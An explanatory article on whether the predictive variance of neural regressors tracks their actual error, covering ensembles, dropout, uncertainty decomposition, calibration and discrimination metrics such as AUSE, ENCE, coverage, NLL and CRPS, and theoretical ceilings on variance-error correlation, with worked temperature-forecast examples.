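# Does a neural regressor's predictive variance track its actual error?

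## What does a predictive variance say, and where does it come from?

A neural regressor is a neural network that predicts a number from an input, such as tomorrow's temperature from today's weather maps, or the energy of a molecule from the positions of its atoms. Many regressors also output a variance, a measure of how far the true value may lie from the prediction. Scientists and engineers use these variances to choose their next experiment and to decide which predictions to act on. Both uses rely on the variance being larger where the prediction is worse.

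Suppose a regressor forecasts 18 °C for noon tomorrow, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 21 °C. The residual (the observed value minus the predicted value) is +3 °C, and the error (the size of the residual) is 3 °C. The error is larger than the standard deviation, but the standard deviation is still correct if the squared errors average 2² = 4 across all forecasts for which the regressor gives a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the residuals also follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centered on zero, about 68% of the errors are smaller than 2 °C and about 95% are smaller than 4 °C.

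The forecast and its standard deviation summarise a predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible values of the target, here the noon temperature, for one input. The variance of that distribution is the predictive variance, and its square root is the predictive standard deviation, written σ. It makes sense to compare the variance with squared error because, when squared error is the penalty, the best single guess from a distribution is its mean, and the expected penalty for that guess, computed under the same distribution, is the variance. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) build on this result from decision theory and stress that the calculation uses only the model's own distribution and does not guarantee that this distribution matches reality.

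### How models produce a variance

The most direct method gives the network two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for the input x. Nix and Weigend introduced this design in 1994. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, describe its usual form, in which an exponential or a similar function keeps the variance positive. Training data contain observed values y but no column of correct variances, so the network has to learn the variance from its own residuals. It does so through the loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for one training example is

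NLL = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant.

The loss term that divides the squared residual by the variance is large when σ is small and the residual is large. The logarithmic term grows with σ, whatever the residual. With a residual of 4, the loss (leaving out the constant) is 2.69 at σ = 2 and 1.89 at σ = 4, so the wider distribution does better. With a residual of 1, the narrower distribution does better, with a loss of 0.82 at σ = 2 and 1.42 at σ = 4. For a single example, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared residual. For a group of examples that must share one variance, it is lowest when that variance equals their mean squared residual, which is the correct value for the group.

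A variance that changes with the input suits heteroscedastic noise, which is stronger for some inputs than for others. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* that when the noise has constant variance (homoscedastic noise), minimising the NLL over the model's parameters amounts to ordinary least squares. The two-output network needs only one training run and one evaluation per prediction, though Sluijterman and colleagues note that its training can be unstable. A single network also provides no measure of how different its prediction would have been had the training gone differently.

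A deep ensemble supplies that measure. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several two-output networks on the same data, by default five, each from a different random starting point and with the data in a different random order. They then treated the members' Gaussians as one equally weighted mixture. For M members with means μₘ and variances σₘ², the mixture has the mean μ\* = (1/M) Σ μₘ and the variance

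σ\*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ\*)²,

that is, the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. The forecast of 18 °C could have come about in this way. Let five networks predict 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 °C, with variances of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The mean is 18, the variances average 2, and the variance of the means is also 2. The total is 4, and σ is 2.

Some people build ensembles from networks with a single output each and treat the spread of the predictions as the whole uncertainty. In the example, this would give a variance of 2 and a σ of 1.4, because it leaves out the noise in the temperature itself. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this on a toy problem of 20 noisy points along a cubic curve and found that it worked less well than also learning the variance.

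Dropout provides something like an ensemble from a single training run. It switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at prediction time and running the same input through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random subset of units and gives a slightly different number, so the passes have a mean and a variance. One drawback, according to Gillis and Trappenberg's *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), is that the thinned networks closely resemble one another. Another is that the dropout rate controls both the size of the uncertainty and how strongly training restrains the network, so a rate that is good for accuracy may be bad for the variance. The variance across passes, like the variance across an ensemble of single-output networks, also leaves out the noise in the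 target. Sluijterman and colleagues remark that the standard version adds this noise as one constant for all inputs.

A Gaussian process, the classical non-neural alternative, models the unknown function as random, with values that are more strongly correlated at inputs that are closer together. Its predictive variance is therefore small near the training data and grows with distance from them.

Language models can provide a predictive variance through repeated random sampling of their output. In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 60-million-parameter language model to predict the efficiency of computer clusters run by Borg, Google's system for assigning jobs to machines. Efficiency here means the amount of computing work done per unit of resource, and Google's own simulator takes 1 to 18 hours to compute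 one value. The model takes a long text of settings and job records as input and outputs a number as tokens for its sign, digits and exponent, so 72.5 becomes a plus sign, 7, 2, 5 and "E-1". At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and drawing tokens at random from these probabilities produces a number. Repeated draws for the same input approximate a predictive distribution. In the Borg tests, the variance of this distribution correlated with the squared error.

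These draws need not follow a Gaussian distribution, and Akhauri and colleagues found distributions with two separate peaks. The variance alone does not show whether there are two peaks. If half the draws fall near 10 and half near 20, the mean is 15 and σ is about 5, although the model almost never produces 15.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) separates two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the target and remains however much data the model gets. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. In the paper's example, a person may be equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, but can resolve only the second by learning more.

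In a deep ensemble, researchers usually treat the average of the members' variances as the aleatoric part and the variance of their means as the epistemic part. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) does this with five networks that forecast a patient's biomarkers, and computes the share of the variance due to disagreement among the networks at each forecast step. This split is a reasonable but rough approximation, because members that share their training data differ only through the randomness of training. Their disagreement therefore cannot reflect how a different sample of data might have shifted all their predictions. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, confirm that ensembles capture only the part of epistemic uncertainty due to the randomness of training, though this was the larger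 part in their experiments.

A more serious gap is that the ensemble formula misses mistakes all the members share. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard decomposition of expected squared error into the variance of the noise, the variance of the prediction across training sets, and the squared bias, where bias is the systematic distance between the average prediction and the true mean. The ensemble formula has no term for bias. If five networks all predict 3 degrees too low, their agreement makes the variance smaller.

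Behind the ensemble formula stands a general identity, the law of total variance. For a target Y and any other quantity Z that Y may depend on,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Z)] + Var(E[Y | Z]).

The total variance is the average variance within the groups that Z defines, plus the variance of the group means. In the ensemble, Z is the choice of member, but it can also be a feature missing from the model's input. For example, a regressor might predict the efficiency of clusters that use two equally common types of hardware, without the type in its input. Clusters of one type have a mean efficiency of 90 with a variance of 9, and clusters of the other have a mean of 110 with a variance of 25. The average variance within a type is 17 and the variance of the two means is 100, so the regressor should predict a variance of 117, which is a σ of about 10.8. If its input included the hardware type, it should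 predict a σ of 3 for the first type and 5 for the second.

For a model without the missing feature, then, the difference between the hardware types is indistinguishable from noise, and a thousand more examples with the same columns would not shrink it. Authors disagree about what to call it. Akhauri and colleagues reserve "aleatoric" for the randomness that would remain given the full state of the cluster, and they count the contribution of unobserved features (the 100 in the example) as epistemic. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the target given the model's features, which makes the whole 117 aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, in effect uses the term as Gruber and colleagues do, since it says that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty but adding examples of the same kind cannot. The definitions given above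 lead to the same answer if "more data" means more examples with the same features. This disagreement over terms has practical consequences, because a reader who learns that a model's uncertainty is "epistemic" may collect more examples when the remedy is a new sensor.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty makes sense only relative to a chosen set of features and a chosen class of models. They add that a new feature tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty, because it explains some of the noise but makes the model harder to fit. Even with the features and model class fixed, there is no agreed measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a learner left with two possible models, each certain of a different answer. Its epistemic uncertainty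 is at its maximum if measured by the models' disagreement, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain. The total matters more than the split when testing whether variance tracks error, because an observed residual contains both the noise and the model's own mistake.

A total variance that is correct on average can still mislead about individual cases. If both types of hardware in the example instead had a mean of 100, with a σ of 1 for one type and 7 for the other, the correct variance without knowing the type would be (1 + 49)/2 = 25. The resulting σ of 5 is five times too wide for the steady clusters and too narrow for the erratic ones. Gruber and colleagues show that this can happen whenever a missing feature affects the noise, even if the feature is useless for predicting the mean. In that case, ordinary training on squared error gives no reason to include it.

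### Why one residual settles nothing

A test set records only the temperature that occurred, not the distribution it came from. The forecast was 18 °C and the thermometer showed 21 °C. A Gaussian with a σ of 2 °C produces an error of at least 3 °C, in either direction, about 13% of the time, and one with a σ of 4 °C does so about 45% of the time, so the observation is consistent with both. A far larger error would be strong evidence against the Gaussian with a σ of 2 °C, but little evidence against its variance if the distribution could have another shape. By Chebyshev's inequality, a distribution with finite variance can produce errors of ten standard deviations or more up to 1% of the time.

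If the forecast is the true mean, the squared residual (9 in this case) equals the true variance on average. A single case still gives a very poor estimate, since for Gaussian noise the standard deviation of the squared residual is 1.4 times the true variance. Averaging over independent cases with the same true variance reduces the typical relative error slowly, to about 45% with 10 cases and 10% with 200. But a regressor rarely predicts the same σ for 200 cases. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, point out that each exact value can be expected only once in a dataset, so they pool predictions with similar values. Every test of a predictive variance is in this sense a test of a group of predictions, and its result can depend on how the tester forms the group.

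### Calibration and discrimination

A regressor is calibrated if its predicted uncertainty matches its observed error on average over a specified group of predictions. Levi and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which the mean squared error of the predictions that share a value of σ must equal σ², for every σ the regressor outputs. Discrimination is how well the predicted uncertainty separates predictions with large errors from those with small ones.

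The clusters with a σ of 1 and 7 show that a regressor can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose a regressor predicts the correct mean of 100 for every cluster and gives each prediction a σ of 5. Its mean squared error over all clusters is 25, which matches its predicted variance, and since 5 is the only σ it outputs, it passes even the demanding test. But its σ can't help an engineer decide which predictions to double-check. Levi and colleagues also point this out about constant uncertainties, and they propose reporting how much σ varies across predictions, relative to its average, alongside the calibration error. Variation is necessary for discrimination but not sufficient, because a σ drawn at random for each cluster would vary a lot without distinguishing accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

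A regressor with the hardware type among its inputs could have both properties by outputting a σ of 1 for the steady clusters and 7 for the erratic ones. If it output 0.1 and 0.7 instead, it would separate the clusters just as well, but its variances would be a hundred times too small. Multiplying every σ by ten would fix this. Rescaling would not help the regressor with a constant σ of 5, because its σ contains no information about which clusters are erratic.

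## How is predicted variance checked against error?

Calibration and discrimination need different tests, and a small data set is enough to work through most of them by hand. Suppose a regressor makes ten temperature forecasts, five with a σ of 1 °C and five with a σ of 2 °C, with these errors:

| σ (°C) | Errors (°C) | Mean error (°C) | Root mean squared error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3, 2.1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
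| 2 | 0.3, 0.8, 1.5, 1.9, 3.1 | 1.52 | 1.80 |

The errors are larger on average where σ is larger, but the errors of high-σ and low-σ forecasts overlap. One forecast with a σ of 2 °C was wrong by 0.3 °C, and one with a σ of 1 °C was wrong by 2.1 °C.

### Order: do larger errors come with a larger σ?

The simplest test of discrimination is a correlation between uncertainty and error. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, is 0.32 between the variance and the squared error of the ten forecasts. Pickering and Sapsis (2022), in *Structure and Distribution Metric for Quantifying the Quality of Uncertainty*, recommend this correlation for people who use the variance to choose where to collect new data, since they need to know where the model is wrong more than by how much. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values to limit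 the influence of a few huge errors, is 0.24.

In a sample this small, a single forecast can change both correlations a lot. Without the forecast that was wrong by 3.1 °C, the Pearson correlation drops to 0.07 and the Spearman correlation to 0.09. The correlations are also hard to interpret, because even a regressor with exactly the right variances scores well below 1.

A sparsification curve shows discrimination in more practical terms. The tester discards the predictions with the largest σ first and plots the error of the rest. Discarding the five forecasts with a σ of 2 °C lowers the mean error from 1.26 to 1.00 °C. If σ contained no information about the errors, the curve would stay roughly flat.

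To turn the curve into a score, testers usually compare it with an oracle curve, which discards the predictions with the largest actual errors first. After five discards, the oracle's mean error is 0.54 °C. The area between the two curves is the area under the sparsification error (AUSE). Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, give it a formal definition:

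AUSE = ∫₀¹ [MAE_σ(α) − MAE_oracle(α)] / MAE dα.

MAE is the mean error over the whole test set, and the other two terms are the mean errors left after discarding the fraction α of predictions with the largest σ or the largest actual error. A lower AUSE is better. The ten forecasts have an AUSE of 0.35 (averaged over the possible orders of discarding forecasts with the same σ), and giving them all the same σ would raise it to 0.49. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses AUSE for models of atoms and notes that, unlike the Spearman correlation, it rises with the size of the errors that σ ranks wrongly.

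A model can have a good AUSE but a poor predictive distribution. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues generated data with two equally likely targets for each input, one above 0.5 and one below it, at a distance that varied with the input. A deep ensemble predicted the midpoint with a wide distribution, so it missed both branches. But the distance from the midpoint to either branch was almost entirely predictable, and the ensemble's AUSE was a nearly perfect 0.007. A more flexible network that learned both branches had a worse AUSE of 0.58 but a much better NLL, −0.65 against the ensemble's 0.81. AUSE helps someone who acts on the midpoint and wants to know how wrong it may be, but not someone who needs to know which values are likely.

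### Why the oracle is the wrong reference

In *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, Pernot (2022) argues against judging a variance by the oracle, because matching the oracle would require something like every error being exactly one σ. A correct variance implies much less. With Gaussian residuals and a σ of 2 °C, about 20% of errors are smaller than 0.5 °C. Large errors should come mostly from predictions with a large σ, but small errors can come from any prediction.

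Even a perfect model can be far from the oracle. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues computed AUSE for the distributions that generated their synthetic data. No model could have better variances, yet AUSE was 0.59 when the noise was constant and 0.23 when it varied with the input. An AUSE of 0.3 may therefore be excellent on one data set and poor on another.

Comparing the regressor's curve with the oracle's also doesn't test calibration. The oracle's curve depends only on the errors, and the regressor's curve depends on the σ values only through their order, so doubling every σ changes neither curve.

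Pernot instead uses a reference curve that shows how the sparsification curve would look if the stated variances were correct. For each σ in the test set, the tester draws an artificial error from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and computes a sparsification curve from these errors. Repeating this many times (500 in Pernot's examples) gives an average curve and a band that contains 95% of the simulated curves. If the regressor's curve leaves the band, the predicted variances do not fit the errors.

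This requires choosing a distribution, and Pernot suggests a Gaussian by default. He tried five shapes and found that the choice hardly affects the reference curve for root mean squared error, although it changes the width of the band. The curve for mean error does depend on the shape. In *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023), he repeats the advice to use root mean squared error and avoid the oracle.

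The reference is easy to calculate for the temperature forecasts because the expected square of each artificial error is σ². The reference for a large test set with the same two values of σ in equal numbers starts at √2.5 = 1.58 °C and falls to 1.00 °C when only forecasts with a σ of 1 °C remain. The observed root mean squared error falls from 1.53 to 1.20 °C. This suggests that a σ of 1 °C is too small, but the evidence is very weak because only five forecasts are left and the band runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 °C. Comparing the same forecasts with the oracle, which ends at 0.60 °C, makes them look far worse than they are.

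In one of Pernot's real examples, a random forest (a non-neural model) made 2,040 predictions about diffusion in materials, with σ values about √2 times too large. The distance between its curve and the reference was 9.5, and anything above 1.1 counted as a failure. Dividing every σ by √2 reduced this distance to 0.77, just under the new limit of 0.83, but would not have changed the distance from the oracle.

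The oracle suits methods that predict the size of the error directly instead of a variance, as Pernot accepts. AUSE can also rank several uncertainty methods that use the same point predictions, because they share one oracle curve. AUSE is less suitable for comparing models with different errors, or for deciding whether a single model is good enough.

### Size: is σ too large or too small?

The most basic test of calibration compares the mean squared error with the mean variance. For the ten forecasts these are 2.34 and 2.5, so σ seems slightly too large. Another test divides each residual by its σ to get a z-score, then averages the squared z-scores, which should give 1. The average is 1.44 for the forecasts with a σ of 1 °C, 0.81 for those with a σ of 2 °C and 1.125 overall, so σ now seems slightly too small. The tests disagree because forecasts with a large σ have more influence on the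 first comparison, while the z-scores put all forecasts on the same scale.

Published data sets contain such conflicts too. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, examined nine data sets from chemistry and materials science and attributed the conflicts to heavy tails, meaning a few values so large that they dominate an average. He then simulated data sets of 5,000 perfectly calibrated predictions. When the tails were heavy, comparing the root mean squared error with the root of the mean variance made σ look too large. The z-scores were reliable in all but the most extreme cases, so he prefers them, but he warns about data in which the z-scores themselves have heavy tails.

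Noisy reference values or a small ensemble can make either test unreliable. If the reference values are noisy, the variance of that noise must be added to the predicted variance before the comparison. According to Pernot's *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022), a σ calculated from the spread of fewer than ten ensemble members is so uncertain that it may be unrealistic to judge calibration from it.

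Averages over the whole test set also allow mistakes to cancel. Across the ten forecasts, the root mean variance (1.58 °C) and the root mean squared error (1.53 °C) differ by only 3%, yet σ is too small in one group and too large in the other. Levi and colleagues therefore make the comparison separately within bins of predictions with similar σ. A plot of root mean squared error against root mean variance is a reliability diagram, and for a calibrated regressor its points lie near the diagonal. (Weather forecasters use a similar comparison, the spread-skill ratio.) The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) summarises the diagram. For N bins, with the root mean variance RMV and the root mean squared error RMSE of each bin j,

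ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j).

With one bin for each σ, the forecasts have an ENCE of (0.2/1 + 0.2/2)/2 = 0.15. The average mismatch across bins is therefore 15%, while the overall comparison gave 3%.

But a perfectly calibrated regressor could also have an ENCE of 0.15. The root mean squared error of a small bin fluctuates by chance, and because ENCE takes absolute values, these fluctuations add up instead of cancelling. For Gaussian errors, a perfectly calibrated regressor has an average ENCE of roughly 0.56/√k with k predictions per bin, which is about 0.25 for bins of 5, 0.10 for bins of 30 and 0.06 for bins of 100. The forecasts' ENCE of 0.15 is therefore lower than a perfectly calibrated regressor would get on average with bins of 5.

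For a fixed test set, the ENCE of a calibrated model grows with the square root of the number of bins, so scores from different binning schemes are not comparable. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, demonstrated this with a simulation in which 5,000 calibrated predictions in 36 bins gave an ENCE of 5%. He suggests calculating ENCE for several numbers of bins, fitting a straight line against the square root of that number and using the line's value at zero as the calibration error. For a published ensemble of neural networks that predicted the energies of 13,885 molecules, the original report gave an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. Using his method, Pernot estimated the calibration error at about 2%, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) stresses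 that, without such a procedure, ENCE has no threshold for judging whether a model is calibrated, and advises keeping at least 30 predictions in each bin.

The same bias distorts comparisons of a model before and after recalibration. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, studied the equivalent binned score for classifiers and found that small test sets inflate it most when the model is well calibrated. The score can therefore understate how much recalibration helped.

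Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. Seven of the ten temperatures lie within one σ of the forecast and nine within two, so coverage is 70% and 90%, compared with the 68% and 95% expected under a Gaussian distribution. A coverage curve extends the comparison to every level from 0 to 100%. Unlike the tests based on variance, coverage depends on the shape of the distribution, so a mismatch may mean σ is wrong or the residuals are not Gaussian.

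Correct coverage at every level does not show that a regressor's predicted uncertainty is informative. Levi and colleagues prove this with a regressor whose predicted uncertainty is random. The target always follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each input, the regressor draws a number from the same Gaussian, independently of the target, and uses its absolute value as the width of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The target divided by this width follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so coverage is exactly right at every level even though the width is unrelated to the error. Levi and colleagues add that a similar construction exists with Gaussian predictions.

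Real models can have good coverage but poor discrimination, or the reverse. Pickering and Sapsis trained a Gaussian process and an ensemble of ten neural networks on nine examples from a wave equation. The Gaussian process's 95% intervals contained 88% of the true values, but the correlation between its variance and its squared error was only 0.45. The ensemble's correlation was 0.69, but its intervals contained just 14% of the true values. The ensemble's variance would therefore be more useful for choosing the next training example, even though its intervals badly understate the error. With more input dimensions, the Gaussian process's intervals contained almost all the true values, but its correlation stayed near zero until it had about a thousand training examples.

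Some researchers now report both kinds of test. For example, *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) gives coverage at one, two and three σ, a binned calibration error, and the Pearson and Spearman correlations.

### Scores for the whole prediction

A scoring rule assigns one number to a predictive distribution and the value that occurred. It is proper if no other prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. A regressor cannot improve its expected score under a proper rule by overstating or understating its uncertainty.

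The NLL, the usual training loss for a network with two outputs, is also a strictly proper score. Pernot writes its average over a test set, for Gaussian predictions, as

NLL = ½ (mean of z² + mean of ln σ² + ln 2π).

For the ten forecasts, this gives ½ (1.125 + 0.693 + 1.838) = 1.83. Dropping the constant from the NLL and doubling the result gives the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which Gruber and Buettner describe as extending squared error to predictions that include a variance.

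The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares cumulative distributions. Let F(t) be the predicted probability that the target is at most t, and let the step function 1{t ≥ y} jump from 0 to 1 at the observed value y. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt.

For a Gaussian prediction with z = (y − μ)/σ, the integral equals

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. The score has the units of the target, and for a prediction without any uncertainty it is simply the error. In the earlier example of an 18 °C forecast and a 21 °C observation, it is 3 °C for a bare point forecast, 1.99 °C with a σ of 2 °C and 1.79 °C with a σ of 4 °C.

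The two scores differ most for extreme errors. A residual of ten σ contributes 50 to the NLL through the squared term but only about 9.4σ to the CRPS, so a few overconfident predictions can greatly increase the average NLL. Both scores depend on both accuracy and the quality of the predicted variances, so a model with small errors and mediocre variances can score better than one with larger errors and perfect variances.

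### When the tests contradict one another

The same ten errors can be scored with other values of σ. In this table, ENCE uses one bin for each distinct σ.

| σ of the two groups (°C) | Spearman | AUSE | Coverage at 1σ and 2σ | ENCE | NLL | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (original) | 0.24 | 0.35 | 70%, 90% | 0.15 | 1.83 | 0.868 |
| 1.53 for all | undefined | 0.49 | 70%, 90% | 0 | 1.84 | 0.874 |
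| 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 20%, 40% | 3.2 | 8.88 | 1.07 |
| 1.2 and 1.8 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 60%, 100% | 0 | 1.80 | 0.864 |

A constant σ of 1.53 °C gives the same coverage as the original values and a perfect ENCE, but it has no discrimination because it is the same for every prediction. Dividing the original values by four preserves their order but makes coverage far too low. Replacing them with 1.2 and 1.8 °C, which match the observed errors, helps or hurts depending on the metric. ENCE falls from 0.15 to 0 and CRPS improves by only half a percent, while coverage at one σ moves from 70% to 60%, further from the ideal 68%.

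Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, investigated how common such contradictions are. They trained deep ensembles of five networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets and evaluated the ensembles with 13 metrics. They then ranked the data sets from best to worst by each metric and checked whether the rankings agreed.

On the real data, most metrics fell into two groups. The first contained NLL, CRPS and other proper scores, along with the root mean squared error and the average width of the predictions, and the second contained metrics based on coverage levels or bins, including ENCE. Agreement between the groups ranged from strong to moderately negative, and one data set ranked among the best in the first group and last in the second. Part of this disagreement is expected. The root mean squared error ignores σ, so its place in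 the first group suggests that those metrics mostly ranked the data sets by how predictable they were.

The recalibration results are harder to dismiss because they compare each model with itself. The authors applied four recalibration methods to the 16 real data sets and counted a metric as improved or worsened if it changed by more than 3%. For nearly every combination of method and data set, at least one metric improved while another worsened. A researcher could therefore present almost any recalibration as a success by choosing the metric afterwards.

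To test which metrics are trustworthy, Wibbeke and colleagues created calibrated predictions by adding Gaussian noise of known σ to the real target values. They then damaged these predictions in four ways, for instance by multiplying every σ or every prediction by 0.9. ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) detected the damage most reliably. The CWC is the average width of the 95% intervals relative to the range of the target. If coverage falls below 95%, this width is multiplied by a penalty of 1 + exp(−50 × (coverage − 0.95)), which is about 13 at a coverage of 90%. They recommend ENCE over CWC for general use because it covers the whole range of σ and does not require choosing a penalty setting or a single coverage level.

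The proper scores did poorly in this experiment, but its design put them at a disadvantage. Multiplying a correct σ by 0.9 raises the expected CRPS by about 0.3%, far below the 3% threshold for counting as worse, while ENCE rises from near zero to 0.11. Multiplying the predictions by 0.9 improved several proper scores, which the paper treats as a mistake. It may not be one, because shrinking a noisy prediction towards zero also shrinks its noise. In this setup, that reduces the expected squared error whenever the target is smaller than about 4.4σ.

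The two recommended metrics, ENCE and CWC, also have faults. Intervals of zero width get a perfect CWC of 0, even if they never contain the true value. On the synthetic data, ENCE tended to rank the data sets in the opposite order to most other metrics. ENCE also requires someone to choose the number of bins, so it is not truly free of settings. Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues used 10 bins and found similar behaviour with 7 and 15, but they advise having at least 500 to 1,000 test examples. In the journal version (2026), they limit their endorsement of ENCE and CWC to their test framework, which assumes Gaussian uncertainty.

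In an earlier comparison of four metrics, which did not include ENCE, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues instead preferred a score based on the coverage curve because it was the most stable and the easiest to interpret. The random regressor of Levi and colleagues would get a perfect result on that score, so the score needs to be paired with a test of whether errors tend to be larger where predicted variance is higher.

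## How strong a correlation could a perfectly honest model show?

For the ten temperature forecasts, the correlation between predicted variance and squared error was 0.32. Even a regressor with exactly the right variances would reach only 0.34 over a long run of such forecasts, because the size of each error would still depend partly on chance.

### The ceiling for variance and squared error

Suppose that every residual equals σZ, where Z is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of σ. This describes an honest model: its mean is right, its σ is right for every input, and the noise is Gaussian. Write V for the variance σ², so that the squared error is VZ². The average of Z² is 1 and the average of Z⁴ is 3. The covariance of variance and squared error is then

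Cov(V, VZ²) = E[V²] − E[V]² = Var(V),

and the variance of the squared error is

Var(VZ²) = 3E[V²] − E[V]² = 3Var(V) + 2E[V]².

The Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If C is the standard deviation of V divided by its mean, this simplifies to

correlation = C / √(3C² + 2).

The correlation rises with C, which measures how much the predicted variance differs across predictions, but it always stays below 1/√3, or about 0.58.

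For the ten forecasts, half with a variance of 1 and half with a variance of 4, C is 0.6 and the formula gives the 0.34 mentioned above. The computer clusters with a σ of 1 and 7 differ far more, but an honest model given the hardware type would still reach a correlation of only 0.44.

*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) proves the bound of 1/√3 in an appendix and uses it to judge an ensemble built on a language model. The ensemble predicts how well a candidate molecule will score relative to others in its batch. On three molecular design tasks, the correlations between its variance and its squared error were 0.47, 0.50 and 0.47. The paper describes these results as near-optimal calibration.

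The numbers don't fully support that description. An honest model would show a correlation of 0.47 if C were 1.14 and 0.50 if C were 1.41. If the ensemble's variances differed more than that, an honest model with the same variances would show a higher correlation than the ensemble did. Like AUSE, the correlation also can't show that the variances are the right size.

### The ceiling for σ and absolute error

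Many studies correlate σ with the size of the error instead. The same steps apply, except that the average of |Z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80. With c for the standard deviation of σ divided by its mean, the covariance of σ and σ|Z| is √(2/π)·Var(σ), and the result is

correlation = √(2/π) · c / √(c² + 1 − 2/π).

This ceiling is higher, because squaring gives the largest errors more influence.

| Relative variation (C or c) | σ² with squared error | σ with absolute error |
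|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Limit | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The same predictions have different values of C and c. For the ten forecasts, c is 0.33 and the ceiling for σ is 0.39, while the observed correlation is 0.30.

Weather forecasters knew these limits decades ago. They run a forecast many times with small changes and use the standard deviation of the results, called the spread, to measure uncertainty. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, trace the limit of √(2/π) to a 1993 paper by Houtekamer. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, give both limits. The correlation is limited because the spread estimates the expected difference between forecast and outcome, not the difference in an individual case, as the American Meteorological Society explains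 in its glossary entry *Spread skill correlation*.

Real forecasts are usually far below the upper limit. Grimit and Mass model the logarithm of σ as Gaussian and put its standard deviation at 0.3 to 0.5 for typical weather ensembles. Under that model, even a perfectly honest forecast would show a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53 between σ and absolute error.

A small ensemble lowers the ceiling further because its variance is a noisy estimate. If the members' predictions and the true value for each input are independent draws from the same Gaussian, and C is 1, using five members lowers the ceiling on the correlation between variance and squared error from 0.45 to 0.32.

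### Why coefficients from different data sets are not comparable

If the noise is constant, a perfect model gives every prediction the same σ. The covariance is then zero, and the correlation is strictly undefined because σ doesn't vary. A model whose σ fluctuates randomly would have a correlation of about zero on the same data. In the formulas, both are the limiting case of no useful variation in σ, although only the perfect model has the right variances.

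The correlation depends on the data as well as the model. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, examined operational forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. They found that regional differences in the correlation were related to differences in how much the spread varied from day to day. A higher correlation in one region therefore need not mean that the forecasts there are better calibrated.

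One remedy is to divide the observed correlation by the one a perfect model would get. Hopson and colleagues did this with rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra basin from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. To simulate a perfect model, they picked one ensemble member at random and treated it as the observation. The observed correlation rose only from 0.33 one day ahead to 0.36 ten days ahead, while the perfect model's correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.49. The ratio therefore rose from about half to almost three quarters.

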